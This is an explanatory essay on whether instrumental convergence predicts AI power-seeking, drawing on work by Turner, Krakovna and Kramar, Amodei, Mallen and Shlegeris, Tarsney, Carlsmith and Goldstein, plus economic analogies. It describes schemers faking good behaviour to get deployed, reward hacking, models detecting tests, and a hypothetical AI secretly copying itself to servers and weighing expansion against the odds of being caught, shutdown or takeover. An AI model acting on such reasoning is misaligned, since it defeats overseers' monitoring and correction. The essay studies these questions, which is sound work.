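Turner has doubts about his earlier work too. He added the note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post irrelevant to alignment in practice. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay about existential risk from AI, he writes that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He blames the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize their reward. He argues that in the most useful modern methods, the reward is a number that controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Training that strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action need not produce a system that seeks reward. An optimal policy, however, earns the most reward by definition, so on his website, TurnTrout, he calls optimal policies a misleading way to think about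 alignment.

Turner still thinks the later theorems, which he proved with Tadepalli, might apply to realistic agents, because they require only that a change of goal can redirect the agent's choices. These include agents that settle for a good enough outcome and agents that sample a few plans at random and take the best. He also finds the theorems informative about any system that decides by estimating how many diamonds or paperclips a choice will lead to. They don't show whether training produces such systems.

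His essay also borrows an argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against counting possible AIs. They were disputing the claim that training will probably produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. One argument for that claim is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are more possible schemers than possible AIs with honest motives. Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns addition from a sample of problems with four-digit numbers. A network could get the whole sample right and still give any answers at all to the other problems. Real networks learn to add, but if every way of filling in the missing answers were equally likely, they would get a new problem right only about once in 18,000 tries, because there are about 18,000 possible sums.

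The example shows that the number of functions that fit the training data is a poor predictor of what training produces. It doesn't show what training will produce, and Turner says it doesn't prove that scheming is impossible. He also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked him about training a powerful AI for an extremely long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learned to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea. This exception is large, because developers now train models to carry out long tasks on their own.

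### Counting only the goals that fit the training

A year before that essay, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) at DeepMind tried to repair the theorems by taking training into account. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, they consider only the reward functions under which everything the agent does in training is optimal. They call these training-compatible goals.

An experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, shows why an agent's behavior in training usually fits more than one goal. Researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end and rewarded it for reaching the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end of the level fitted its behavior equally well as goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

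Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a state it never encountered in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it has never visited didn't affect its behavior in training, so rearranging them still gives a training-compatible goal. Suppose a goal favors shutting down, and the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other many times, so under the new goal it carries on. If there are *n* such states, the agent carries on under a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals. With three states this is 3/4, the same as in the corridor.

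They list six simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on how likely these are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that no reward is negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training. Some of these assumptions exclude important cases. If rewards could be negative, an agent that disliked every other state it could reach would prefer to shut down. The shutdown state also has to be new to the agent. If developers had rewarded shutdown during training, its reward could no longer be swapped with the rewards for other states.

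The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept, because it makes what the agent values in new situations unrelated to what it values in familiar ones. Belrose and Pope's network would fail at addition if it worked that way. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent kept doing one of the two things that anyone could have predicted from the training levels, rather than heading for an arbitrary spot. The theorem is good evidence that good behavior in training leaves an agent's behavior elsewhere undetermined, but it gives little reason to put the probability of avoiding shutdown at three in four.

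### Agents with many motives

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, criticizes a different argument that also starts from training. According to this argument, a model trained on many tasks learns a general habit of seeking power because gaining power helps with nearly all of them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that an AI with the wrong goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize misbehavior. That good behavior would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the wrong goals behind it.

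In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei replied that such reasoning mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out to be wrong. One hidden assumption, he writes, is that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and cares only about results. His company's researchers have found that models are messier than this. Models first pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from an enormous amount of human writing, and later training seems mostly to select among these personas. Later training can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goals.

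A forecaster who relies on instrumental convergence asks which means would serve most ends. This works for an agent that chooses its means the same way. But someone following a recipe doesn't consider every action that might improve their chances of making a cake. Similarly, a model that learned programming from programmers may just start writing code, even if it could explain why controlling a data center would make success slightly more likely.

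Amodei still considers the danger real, and he defends a milder argument for it. Training gives models many strange behaviors that nobody intended. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and a few may be both. A model trained on science fiction might imitate its rebellious machines, and one trained on ethical writing might conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. A model might also seek power because it had picked up the personality of a fictional villain, rather than as a means to some other goal. A forecaster who considered only which means are useful for many goals would miss most of these possibilities.

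Someone who trusts the older argument can reply that Amodei is describing models that mostly do things people have done before. As tasks get longer and less familiar, a model will have fewer examples to follow and will have to reason more from ends to means. Amodei partly supports this reply, since he says that more capable models are more coherent over long periods because long tasks require it.

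### Predicting motives from what training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a procedure for working out which motives a model will end up with, which Amodei does not. They start with "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside an AI that affect its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some. If reaching for trash earns reward, training strengthens the pattern. They call a pattern a motivation if it favors whatever actions should lead to some result. They use the word to describe behavior and don't claim that the AI contains a separate part corresponding to it.

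People who make this case expect training to favor patterns in an AI that produce behavior that strengthens those patterns. To apply this idea, a forecaster draws a causal diagram of training, picks a motivation, and asks whether an AI that competently pursued it would end up with more influence over what the finished system does. She can often answer this without knowing which actions the AI would take.

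Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model that grades the work. Some of the tests contain mistakes. An AI that tries to write exactly the code its developers want will lose reward on the faulty tests, so the intended motivation isn't the one that training favors most. Three other kinds do as well as possible:

- *Fitness-seekers* want the reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as continuing to influence what the system does.
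- *Schemers* want something that they can get only later, such as paperclips in the distant future. They score well so that developers will deploy them.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrow motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the grader in another, which add up to high-scoring behavior.

After training, fitness-seekers will probably go on doing whatever seems to be rewarded in their immediate surroundings. A kludge's behavior depends on which motivations it combines, and it may simply carry on much as it did in training. Schemers will try to gain power, because long-run power helps with almost any long-term goal. Instrumental convergence therefore applies here only to schemers. In the earlier calculation that gave computing power a probability of 74%, the forecaster had to guess how much weight to put on goals that favor it. The selection model is a way to estimate such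 weights from how the AI was trained.

High reward alone doesn't determine an AI's motives, because training is never thorough enough to remove every motive that earns less than the maximum. Some motives are also more likely than others before selection. Current models, for example, stay fairly close to what they learned from human writing, and many probably never try certain ways of cheating that would have earned more reward. Schemers may be at a disadvantage because they have to spend time reasoning about why a high score is useful. Mallen and Shlegeris also count the great variety of long-term goals as a reason to expect scheming, a kind of argument Turner rejects. Mallen and Shlegeris compare predicting motives this way to Bayesian inference, with these considerations as the prior probabilities and selection as the evidence.

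In an invented case, training triples the likelihood of each of the three high-scoring kinds relative to the intended motivation. Developers then test the AI and discard it if they detect a problem. Their tests catch half of the fitness-seekers and kludges but only a fifth of the schemers, and produce no false alarms.

| Motivation | At the start | After training | If the AI passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
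| Intended | 60% | 33% | 48% |
| Fitness-seeker | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| Kludge | 25% | 42% | 30% |
| Schemer | 5% | 8% | 10% |

Mallen and Shlegeris warn that testing makes scheming more likely, along with the intended motivation, because schemers want to be deployed and so have a reason to pass. For instance, developers might credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants only reward will take the offer and expose itself, while a schemer has reason to refuse. A schemer may still give itself away if it can't tell a test from a real opportunity.

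The table depends on numbers that nobody knows, and watching the AI during training won't reveal them. Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that all the best-scoring motivations produce the same behavior in training. A model that cheats on its tests might be seeking reward, scheming, or acting on a narrow habit of cheating on tests. Krakovna and Kramar expressed the same difficulty as a set of compatible goals. The selection model reduces this difficulty by ranking the candidates but doesn't remove it.

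Mallen also regrets not having stressed how much the model leaves out. An AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and he thinks this could be the main influence on its motives. Groups of AIs might develop something like a culture that shapes their motives, just as culture, along with natural selection, has done much to shape human motives. The order of events in training could matter too. If developers penalize an AI early on for one kind of cheating, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded, and a prediction based only on a diagram of which behaviors are rewarded would then be wrong.

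### How far trained character carries over

Any forecast based on an AI's training has to extend what the AI learned to situations it didn't meet in training. Anthropic has published some evidence about how well this works, because it tries to give Claude a character that will hold up in new situations. It trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Rules can't cover every subject that millions of people raise with Claude, so the company relies on Claude's values where no rule applies. Amodei wrote in January that training at the level of character and identity generalizes surprisingly well, though he added that there is no way to know for sure.

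He also describes an experiment with a surprising result. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways too. According to Amodei, this happened because Claude concluded it must be a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by asking Claude to cheat, telling it that this would help them understand the environments. Someone who knew every detail of the original training could easily have expected the stricter instruction to be safer.

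A model can also behave well on one kind of task but not on another. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that sought to cheat for reward when it wrote code but behaved as intended in conversation. Someone who had only chatted with it would have wrongly predicted how it would behave when coding.

Testing a model in more settings helps only if it behaves in the tests as it would elsewhere. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some of Anthropic's tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers who keep finding faults may end up training on something close to their own tests, which would teach the model to behave well in tests or to recognize them. They think this happened to some extent with Sonnet 4.5.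 A forecaster may therefore be unable to tell from a good test result whether training changed the model's character or only its behavior in tests.

Her difficulty may grow as AIs become more capable. Bostrom expected convergent reasons to be a better guide to more intelligent agents, but forecasts from training could become less reliable. Amodei notes that a more powerful Claude, acting on a larger scale, could encounter new situations that bring out problems nobody had observed before.

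## Situations in which instrumental convergence gives no definite answer

If a forecaster rejected all of these criticisms, treated an agent's goals as a random draw and assumed that the agent pursues them competently, she still couldn't predict some choices. Tarsney, who thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, proves that such choices exist.

### Two kinds of influence

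Suppose a hat holds ten tickets, each naming a different outcome. Someone will draw one at random, and that outcome will happen. Before the draw, an agent may change the tickets in one of two ways. Under option A, it removes a ticket of its choice, which leaves nine outcomes with a probability of 1/9 each. Under option B, it adds two more copies of a ticket of its choice, which gives that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

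These are the options in Tarsney's proof when there are ten outcomes, though the hat is only an illustration. He compares an agent that is easy to please, which dislikes only one outcome, with one that is hard to please, which likes only one. A liked outcome has a utility of 1 and a disliked outcome has a utility of 0.

| | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (likes nine outcomes) | 1 | 11/12, or 0.917 |
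| Hard to please (likes one outcome) | 1/9, or 0.111 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent removes the only ticket that would not satisfy it, which guarantees that it will be satisfied, while the hard-to-please agent adds copies of the only ticket that would satisfy it.

The symmetry assumption isn't enough to predict whether the agent will choose A or B, because it requires each outcome to be equally likely to be among those the agent likes but doesn't specify how many the agent likes. It allows one distribution in which almost every agent is easy to please and chooses A, and another in which almost every agent is hard to please and chooses B. Any complete ranking of situations by power must place A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. Either way, some allowed distribution makes the ranking a bad predictor of the agent's choice. This result is Tarsney's Proposition 5.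 His other four propositions avoid the problem because they compare only some pairs of situations.

Giving each situation a score does not settle which one an agent would choose. Tarsney considers a score that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. With ten outcomes, A scores about 0.555 and B about 0.583, so B confers more power by this measure, but agents that are easy to please would still choose A.

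Most agents fall between these extremes. An agent prefers A if the average utility of the eight outcomes between its worst and its best is more than five-eighths of the way up from worst to best. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform, this happens only 11% of the time, so the forecaster should predict B. But if each outcome independently has an 80% chance of satisfying the agent completely and a 20% chance of being worthless to it, the agent chooses A about 87% of the time. Both ways of drawing the utilities treat all ten outcomes alike, and the forecaster knows nothing that favors one over the other.

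### When convergent means conflict

Bostrom lists survival and resources as separate instrumental goals, but an agent may have to give up some of one to get more of the other, as when it must choose between building defenses and building factories.

Suppose an agent has copied itself onto a few rented servers without anyone noticing. It can stay small, which is worth 0.6 to it, or rent a thousand more servers, which would be worth 0.9. The extra servers might lead the hosting company to investigate and shut it down, and being shut down is worth 0. The agent should expand if the chance of being shut down is below one in three. For an agent that got only 0.3 from staying small, the threshold would be two in three. A forecaster who knew only that both agents wanted to survive and gain computing power could not predict what either would do.

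Growing stronger can also provoke an attack. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies research on the causes of war to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power. If one side expects its rival to be much stronger soon, it can't trust any deal they make now, because the rival will be able to demand better terms later. It may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The rising side may foresee such an attack and strike first.

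An agent in this position might protect itself by growing in secret or by not growing at all. Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a rising country could prevent a war by committing not to become much more powerful, if it could make the commitment credible. An agent that made such a commitment would be giving up resources in order to survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with the conflict between hiding and expanding by having their imagined AI hide until it is safe and then expand. This makes sense if the agent has time to wait. But if its developers plan to replace it next month, or a competitor is about to finish a more capable system, hiding may make the agent miss its only chance to expand.

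Other commonly listed instrumental goals can conflict too. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, the less capable of which might destroy itself to let the other take over. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, observes that an agent that likes to keep its options open might lose some by disempowering humanity, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

### When other agents are present

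Two agents that both want resources may fight over them or divide them. Goldstein explains the choice with the bargaining model of war. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning everything, but a war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side then expects to get 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the resources from war. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both, so we might expect them to make a deal.

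But what the two sides do also depends on what they believe. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

Even complete knowledge of what both sides want may not be enough to predict what they will do. In Goldstein's example, a human side and an AI side are already at war, and each must decide whether to limit the fighting. The first number in each pair is the human side's payoff and the second is the AI side's.

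| | AI side fights a total war | AI side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Human side fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Human side limits the war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is restraint or total war. Mutual restraint and mutual total war are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. With these payoffs, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. A forecaster who knew every payoff in the table still might not know which result to predict.

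*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that situations with several agents generally have more than one equilibrium, and that some can be much better for everyone than others. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily lead agents to the better one. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accepts that the ability to cooperate is often instrumentally useful, but argues that bargaining well is a separate skill from competence at other tasks. Agents may have different ideas of what is fair, or may each have committed to demands that the other can't accept. Clifton adds that the ability to make credible promises doesn't solve this last problem, because an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

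Some situations with several agents allow a definite forecast. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs will probably be in this position under today's law. They think that letting AIs make contracts and hold property could reduce the risk of conflict. If so, a forecaster would need to know about the law as well as the agents, since AIs with the same goals might attack under one legal system and trade under another.

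Seeking power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. In his sense of power, each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others.

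### When the cost or risk is unknown

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people, including himself in earlier work, often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In an essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, he argues that showing an AI has *some* incentive to seek power isn't enough. He compares the AI's best plan for seeking power with its best alternative by asking how likely the plan is to succeed, how much the AI wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

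His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name, and if she fails, she may go to prison.

She would find $10 million useful in all of the following cases, but whether she steals it depends on how the answers interact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values keeping her job at 60, a life on the run with the money at 90, and failure at 10. Her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 10. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45, so she keeps her job. She would steal if she valued the job at only 30, or if her chance of success rose above about 71%. But if her dislike of lying and stealing lowered the value of success by 50, she would keep her job even with a 95%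 chance of success.

### When the goal is cheap to satisfy

An agent may also want something that takes few resources. In a more extreme version of his 32-paperclip example, Bostrom describes an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check its work and make spares. Carlsmith comments in an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that the silliness of this example shows how little Bostrom imagines a takeover would require of the AI.

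Suppose an AI wants only one paperclip and is already 99.9% sure that it has made it. Controlling the world would make it 99.9999% sure. If a failed attempt would lose it the paperclip, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 0.1%. Another AI values every paperclip equally, has a thousand of them and could make a million by taking over. If failure would lose it the thousand, it should try if the chance of failure is below 99.9%. Both AIs want paperclips, and more resources would give them more paperclips or greater certainty of having them, but those facts alone don't determine whether an AI should try to take over.

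A second desire can also change the first AI's decision. In Carlsmith's example, you want only to spend next week with your family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but if it meant spending a month away from home hacking computers and building infrastructure, you would probably stay with your family.

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) suggests that if reliably safe AI proves infeasible, developers could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. This would require good control over the AI's preferences. Even one open-ended preference, like some that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have, would still give the AI a reason to expand.

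### What, how much and when

Even a forecaster who correctly predicts that an agent will gather resources may not know what to watch for. A security team that expects an AI to seek computing power could look for stolen passwords, purchases from cloud companies, or persuasive requests to the AI's developers. If the team watches only for theft, it will miss purchases and requests. A longer list would help, but as Bostrom warns, a superintelligence may use means that nobody has thought of.

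How far an agent will pursue a means is also uncertain. As Thorstad's example of money showed, an agent can pursue something without pursuing it to an extreme degree. What he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. To defend that claim, a forecaster needs some reason to think that the agent won't stop at a moderate amount.

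How many resources an agent gathers can depend heavily on how much time it has. For example, an AI might want as many paperclips as possible by a deadline. It starts with one factory and can stop production for two years to double its capacity, at any time and as often as it likes. Its best plans for different deadlines are as follows.

| Deadline | Time spent expanding | Final capacity |
|---|---|---|
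| 3 years | None | 1 factory |
| 5 years | 2 years | 2 factories |
| 11 years | 8 years | 16 factories |
| 21 years | 18 years | 512 factories |

Each of the four AIs expands until three years before its deadline and then makes paperclips. The prediction "It will acquire more factories" is false of the AI with the three-year deadline and true of the other three, but one of those acquires a single factory and another acquires 511. Those three behave identically for the first two years, so watching them during that time wouldn't help a forecaster tell them apart. Without knowing an AI's deadline, the forecaster could not say when it would stop expanding or how large it would become.

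Carlsmith writes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not bother to hack into other computers, because it would have no time to use them. He doesn't see a strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan over an unlimited future, but he expects companies to want some that plan over fairly long periods, such as an AI that helps a business grow over five years. An AI could also come to care about the distant future without anyone intending it, for example if it interprets "avoid harm" to include harm centuries from now.

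### An agent within reach of near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks his results are more informative about an agent that has a good chance of gaining *absolute* power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No lottery can be better for an agent than getting its favorite outcome for certain. An agent that wants to protect itself from disasters and one that wants to promote a single rare outcome could both use absolute power to get what they want, so the difficulty with the ten tickets seems to disappear. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that agents will find nearly absolute power nearly as attractive.

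Suppose the agent in the ticket example can either choose between A and B as before or gamble for the power to make any one of the ten outcomes 99% likely, with the remaining 1% divided equally among the other nine. If it loses the gamble, it gets nothing.

| | Best of A and B | Value of near-absolute power | Highest risk of failure it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | 0.25 | 0.99 | 75% |
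| Utilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 0.625 | 0.995 | 37% |
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.999 | None |

The easy-to-please agent can already guarantee a good outcome by removing one ticket, so even a free offer of near-absolute power would leave it slightly worse off. This is consistent with Tarsney's claim that such power will tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. Most agents in the table would accept a substantial risk to gain such power, and the forecaster can predict this without knowing which outcomes they like.

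The method works best for a superintelligence with no rivals. Bostrom calls this position a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the AI can take over very easily and in many different ways. The chance of failure then hardly matters, and the AI has little reason to hide or bargain. Most of its scruples hardly matter either, because it can probably find some route to power that doesn't violate them. Its decision then depends on whether it would get more of what it wants after a takeover than it would otherwise, and Carlsmith points out that even a slight gain would be enough to favor taking over.

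Even an AI that could take over might have reasons not to. In his earlier essay, Carlsmith notes that you might gladly accept a peaceful and flourishing kingdom, but not if you could conquer it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. The AI's choice therefore depends on the kind of takeover available to it. An AI with the equivalent of a family to stay home with might also refuse a takeover that interrupted what it was doing. One can reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could avoid both the damage and the interruption, but each such reply assumes an even more powerful AI. And a forecaster who is confident that the AI will take control still doesn't know how or when it will do so, or what it will do afterward.

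It is uncertain whether any AI will be in this position. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities increase extremely fast, but not obvious even then. The first superintelligence would appear in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AIs, some of which might be monitoring it, and competing projects might not be far behind.

Tarsney says that convergence may reveal relatively little about agents in a world with many powers, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking more is risky. Suppose ten equally strong superintelligences could either share all resources equally or fight until one of them won, destroying 20% of the resources. Each could expect 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of the resources from fighting and 0.1 from sharing. An agent that valued every unit of resources equally would share. An agent that valued each extra unit less than the last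 would also share, because risk-averse agents prefer a sure share to a gamble for everything, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe in a reply to their critics. But an agent whose goal required more than half of the resources would fight, because a tenth would be useless to it. To predict what the agents will do, a forecaster again has to know how much they value different shares of the resources.

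Rivals restrain an agent only if they are strong enough. Cappelen and colleagues note that countries deter one another by being able to inflict damage, and that it isn't clear humans could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. Goldstein likewise excludes such AIs from his study of war, comparing them to people who step on anthills. So even if we couldn't predict how ten superintelligences would treat one another, we might be better able to predict how they would treat us. Carlsmith points out that if a group of AIs could easily coordinate to take over, the argument about a single dominant AI would apply to the whole group. The argument would be weaker if some members wanted humans to stay in control, because they might refuse to join or might bargain for a share on our behalf.

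### Facts that would make the forecast definite

In each of these situations, a forecaster could make a definite prediction if she knew a little more.

| What she wants to predict | What she would need to know |
|---|---|
| Which kind of power the agent will choose | How many outcomes it likes nearly as much as its favorite |
| Whether it will expand or stay unnoticed | How likely others are to notice it, what they would do, and what it would lose by waiting |
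| Whether it will fight or make a deal | What each side believes about the other's strength and plans, and whether they can make binding promises |
| Whether it will take a risk to gain power | Its chance of success, and how it values success, failure, the steps along the way and the best alternative |
| Whether it will stop once its goal is nearly satisfied | How much it would gain from more resources, and what else it wants |
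| What it will gather, how much and by when | Its deadline, how fast it can grow, and which tools and accounts it can use |

None of these facts fully describes the agent's final goal. The forecaster with the hat needs to know only roughly how the agent's utilities are spread out, not what is written on the tickets. But she would have to learn this from the agent's training or behavior, so she would again face the difficulties of predicting motives from training.

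Facts about the agent's surroundings are easier to learn, and people can change some of them. Carlsmith calls changing them "option control", as opposed to shaping the agent's motives. Suppose better monitoring raises the chance of discovering the agent on the rented servers from 20% to 40%. The value of expanding then falls from 0.72 to 0.54, below the 0.6 value of staying small, so the agent stays small. Cappelen and colleagues give an example of the opposite effect, in which people constantly destroy and replace AIs and frustrate most of their goals. An AI that wanted power or survival would then be more likely to do something catastrophic.

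A change in agents' surroundings doesn't always have a predictable effect. Clifton warns that AIs that could make more credible commitments might use them to make threats more often, which could lead to greater losses from conflict. A forecaster who learned only that two AIs had gained this ability would not know whether to expect more conflict or less.

But she may not need exact figures. With the original values, the agent on the servers will expand if the chance of discovery is anywhere between 5% and 30%, so a rough estimate in that range is enough. If her estimate ranges from 30% to 40%, she can't predict what the agent will do.

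## How well incentives alone predict people, firms and states

Economists and political scientists often predict what people will do from the situation they face, knowing little about their minds. Researchers have tested such predictions for decades, but nobody can yet test forecasts about a superintelligence. The results of these tests give some idea of when a forecaster can predict what an agent will do without knowing much about its goals.

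### Shoppers and traders who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people will buy less of something when its price rises, almost regardless of what they want. Suppose a crowd of shoppers each have $100 to spend on apples and bread. They ignore prices and divide their money at random, with every division equally likely, so on average they spend $50 on apples. The average shopper therefore buys 50 apples when they are $1 each and 25 when they are $2 each.

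In Peck's (2006) general formula, average purchases equal the average share of the budget spent on the good, times the budget, divided by the price. If the shoppers spent an average of 30% on apples instead of half, their purchases would still fall by half, from 30 to 15. The blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker's conclusion that households behave "as if" they were irrational as much as they behave "as if" they were rational, because falling demand supports both descriptions equally well. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* argues that Becker's model leaves the "as if" defense of rationality weak, although economists had commonly assumed that people were rational until proven otherwise.

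The prediction is about the crowd, though. A single shopper who divides her money at random each time has a 25% chance of buying *more* apples after the price doubles.

Becker's argument also assumes a little about what people want. The budget alone guarantees only that nobody can buy more than 50 apples at $2. To predict an average of 25, Becker has to assume that the price doesn't affect how people divide their money. Shoppers who each needed exactly 40 apples would buy 40 at either price. An Econlib article adds that the argument works only for constraints that directly change people's options. It also cites a reply by the economist Israel Kirzner, who argued that a market can settle down only if some of the people in it act with a purpose, because they can't all just accept the going price.

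Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs' only rule was never to sell below cost or buy above what the item was worth to them. This was enough for the market to achieve close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

To see why the rule matters so much, suppose a seller can make a chair for $40 and a buyer values it at $100. If they trade, they gain $60 in total, whatever the price. Programs that follow the rule can trade only at a price between $40 and $100, so neither can lose. Without the rule, the seller might sell the chair to someone who values it at $10, and together they would lose $30.

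*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the result but found that it depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's rules. Sunder (2022) writes in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes but not others. In the chair example, an observer who knew nothing about how the traders think could predict the $60 gain but not how they would split it.

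These results support instrumental convergence less than they might seem to, because they take the constraints as fixed. Becker's shoppers never try to get a second $100, and Gode and Sunder's programs can't break the rule against losses. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will try to loosen their constraints, for example by earning or stealing more money. A forecaster could use Becker's reasoning to predict that AI agents with fixed budgets will, on average, buy less computing power when its price doubles, but not to predict whether they will try to increase their budgets.

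### Competition in place of good judgment

Competition can make behavior predictable even when the competitors don't know which choices will succeed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that soon only the travelers on that road will still be moving, because the rest will have run out of gas. If the gas is moved to another road, travelers stranded there can drive again, so the traffic shifts even though no one has changed course.

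Alchian thinks that markets work partly by eliminating firms that lose money, whatever their owners intended. Suppose wages rise, and every owner tells a researcher that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already used few workers relative to machinery now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using fewer workers, as economists would have predicted, even if every owner kept his word. Owners also copy whatever seems to have worked for others, which spreads successful habits faster.

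Alchian argues that a firm must make some profit to survive, but it doesn't have to maximize profit. It only has to do better than its actual rivals. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. The market can also select only from methods that firms have tried, and the best method may not be among them. He therefore predicts which types of firm will become more common, but not that any particular firm will change. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, take Alchian's argument to mean that economists can model firms as if they were rational, even though they aren't.

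He also warns against inferring skill from survival. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping as soon as the players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Likewise, if enough firms started out, one that has lasted a century may have been lucky.

### Where the situation leaves little choice

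The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn used a similar idea in 1994 to explain when rational choice theory succeeds. The theory predicts that people will choose the best means to their ends. Psychologists had found many cases in which people don't, but Satz and Ferejohn replied that the theory needn't describe anyone's thoughts. Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016) summarizes their view that the theory is most credible under scarcity, when the situation severely limits people's choices. A forecaster can then work out an agent's interests from the position it occupies.

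A firm in a competitive market has to make money or shut down. A political party has to win votes, which makes it much more predictable than an individual voter. Satz and Ferejohn also use the political scientist James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation and therefore avoid risks. Suppose a family needs 100 sacks of grain to get through the year. Its usual seed reliably yields 110 sacks, while a new kind is equally likely to yield 200 or 60. The new seed yields more on average, 130 sacks, but a neighbor could predict that the family will plant the usual one without knowing what it would do with any extra grain. If the family already had a full barn, its choice would depend on what it wanted the grain for.

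Satz and Ferejohn think the theory does worse with individual consumers, who can keep buying an overpriced shampoo for years without being forced to stop. They propose a kind of substitution test. If the situation explains the behavior, the same pattern should appear with different people in it.

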